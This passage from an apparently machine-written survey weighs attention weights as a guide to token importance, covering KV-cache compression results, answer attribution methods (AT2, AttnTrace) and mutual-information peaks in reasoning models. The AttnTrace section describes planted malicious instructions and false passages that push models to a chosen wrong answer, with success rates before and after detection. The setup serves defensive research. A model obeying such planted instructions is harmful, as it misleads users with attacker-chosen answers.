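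Hwang and colleagues removed many sets of entries from the cache of Llama 3.1 8B and tested how well different criteria predicted the change in the model's predictions. SnapKV's attention scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual change. CAOTE, which uses weights and value vectors to estimate the change in the attention output, reached 0.53. Estimating the change in the prediction raised the correlation to 0.67 when they scored entries one by one, and to 0.77 when they scored each set as a whole. Most of the improvement over attention scores in this test therefore came from accounting for how a change affects the prediction and how the discarded entries interact, rather than from adding the value vectors.

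They also measured performance on RULER, a set of retrieval and aggregation tasks, with texts of 16,000 tokens. With its full cache, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.0. The columns show its scores after each method had discarded part of the cache:

| Basis for keeping entries | 10% discarded | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention so far (SnapKV) | 74.0 | 72.3 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 28.8 |
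| Predicted future attention (Expected Attention) | 74.6 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 51.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention and value vectors (CAOTE) | 74.3 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| Estimated change in prediction (Hwang and colleagues) | 74.8 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 52.5 |

Attention weights identify the least important quarter of the cache reasonably well, and the best method scores only 1.5 points higher there. They are much worse at identifying the most important tenth. The comparison has no random baseline, so the good result for the least important quarter may arise partly because a model can do without much of a long text.

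The second row suggests a different difficulty. A system has to decide what to discard before it knows which tokens will come next, and those tokens may depend on states that received little attention earlier. So a system that relies on past attention can discard an important state even if attention ranks the states correctly at every moment. Predicting future attention improved the score without using any information about how the output would change. But when 90 per cent of the states were discarded, it did worse than SnapKV for Gemma 3 12B on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts.

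Another weakness of attention weights is that several states with the same content can all receive high weights, especially when a model writes out long chains of reasoning. Hwang and colleagues compressed the cache of generated tokens to about a twelfth of its size in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. With up to 8,192 generated tokens, the model solved 84.2 per cent of mathematics problems with its full cache and 58.8 per cent when SnapKV compressed it. R-KV, which combines attention with a check for redundant tokens, reached 79.2 per cent, close to the 80.4 per cent of the method that estimates the change in prediction. On a harder set of competition problems, R-KV did slightly better than that method. Much of SnapKV's loss may therefore have come from keeping several heavily attended states with the same content.

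Dangal and Shakya warn that systems such as H2O and SnapKV may discard tokens whose hidden states still matter. The RULER scores support this warning for severe compression, but they fall only slightly when a system discards just the lowest-ranked quarter of tokens.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Users often want to know which passages of a prompt led to an answer. The simplest way to estimate this from attention is to average, over all heads and layers, the weights from the answer's tokens to each passage. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that this average has worked well for some models and badly for others. They show why with an example in which Phi-3.5-mini is asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended strongly to the lengths of the kicker's three field goals (27, 21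 and 25 yards), while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

Their method, AT2, gives each head h its own coefficient θ_h. The score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ θ_h A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples and hid a random half of the tokens in each one, 32 times over. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards the method can score the passages behind a new answer without removing anything.

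Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measuring the fall in the answer's log-probability, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. It did about as well as methods that require many new removals for each answer, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand.

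So the weights of individual heads together contain much of the information needed to predict the effect of a removal. But the method had to learn from actual removals which heads are informative, so it shares the limits of those removals. A heat map of one arbitrary head, or of the average across heads, hasn't been calibrated against removals at all.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on answers whose cause they knew. They planted malicious texts in long prompts. These texts either instructed the model to give a certain wrong answer or contained false information supporting that answer. The researchers then used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer.

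Plain averaging has two weaknesses in this task. Attention within a passage tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise. Wang and colleagues therefore average the weights of only the five most-attended tokens in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer. If m tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none of them can receive more than 1/m of its attention. To reduce this spreading, the method scores a random 40 per cent of the passages at a time and averages the scores over 30 draws.

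The table gives the share of the five named passages that were malicious, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three datasets contained planted instructions and the last three contained false information:

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 77 | 72 | 81 | 87 | 75 | 84 |
| Learned coefficients (AT2) | 87 | 86 | 95 | 66 | 66 | 60 |
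| Wang and colleagues' method | 99 | 96 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 89 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17 | 21 | 19 | 24 | 27 | 34 |
| Using one passage at a time | 94 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 77 | 74 |

AT2 beat plain averaging on planted instructions but did worse on false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads differ between tasks, which would limit how well learned coefficients transfer from one task to another. Their method treats all heads alike and still did best, so choosing heads is not the only way to improve on plain averaging.

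Removing one passage at a time did far worse than any use of attention. The attackers had planted several texts with the same purpose, so the model still gave the wrong answer when only one was removed. The same problem arose with *delightful* and *charming*, but here we know that the planted texts were responsible. This shows that attention can be the better guide when it disagrees with single removals.

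Removing the passages as a group confirms this. With three malicious texts per prompt, the planted instructions succeeded in 77 per cent of cases on MuSiQue, but in only 1 per cent after Wang and colleagues removed the five passages their method ranked highest. For false information on NQ, the success rate fell from 49 to 4 per cent, slightly below the 6 per cent of cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer without any attack. Each NQ prompt had 50 passages, so five chosen at random would include all three malicious ones only about once in 2,000 tries.

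However, malicious texts are easier to find than ordinary evidence. The planted instructions repeated the user's question and stated the answer the model was to give, while the evidence for an honest answer may be scattered across a document and worded differently from the question.

One result also makes it doubtful that the method works by describing a particular model's computation. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues traced GPT-5's wrong answers with the attention of Llama 3.1 8B. This worked almost as well. On NQ, removing the passages it identified cut the attacks' success rate from 42 to 4 per cent. Since Llama's weights can't record what GPT-5 did, they must reflect something about the texts that would lead many language models to the same answer, much as the weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's BiLSTM helped a simpler network. This makes attention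 more useful in practice, but it also means that finding the right passages doesn't prove that the weights are faithful.

### Mutual information while a model reasons

Removal tests and attribution both measure what the output depends on. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, which found that information peaks at words such as "So" and "Wait", instead measures how much a reasoning model's hidden states reveal about the correct answer while it solves a mathematics problem. At each step, it compares the hidden state of the newly generated token with the hidden state the model produces when it reads the correct solution.

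The comparison uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which checks whether samples that are similar in one variable tend to be similar in the other. It doesn't require sorting vectors into clusters, which Wen and colleagues did. But its value is not measured in bits, and it depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

A step counts as a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile of all steps by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common outlier rule. In six reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent of steps were peaks. Models without special training for reasoning had lower values and weaker peaks. The words associated with the peaks are those the hidden states predict when passed through the model's output layer.

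The paper also proves bounds on the model's error rate that become tighter as the states together carry more information about the answer. These bounds depend only on the information each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas the measured peaks show how much each state reveals by itself. Several peaks may reflect the same information, so more peaks don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

There is some evidence that the states at the peaks are useful. Passing them through part of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a second time raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition by 20 per cent in relative terms. Extra computation at other positions might also have helped, so the gain alone doesn't show that the states at the peaks matter more than others.

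The study does not compare the peaks with attention weights, so it offers no equivalent of Wen and colleagues' finding about text classifiers. The peaks also relate to the correct answer rather than the model's own output, so a state that leads the model into a mistake could have a low value. Later tokens would not necessarily attend most to the peaks, because an informative state can pass its content to the next few positions, which later tokens may attend to instead.
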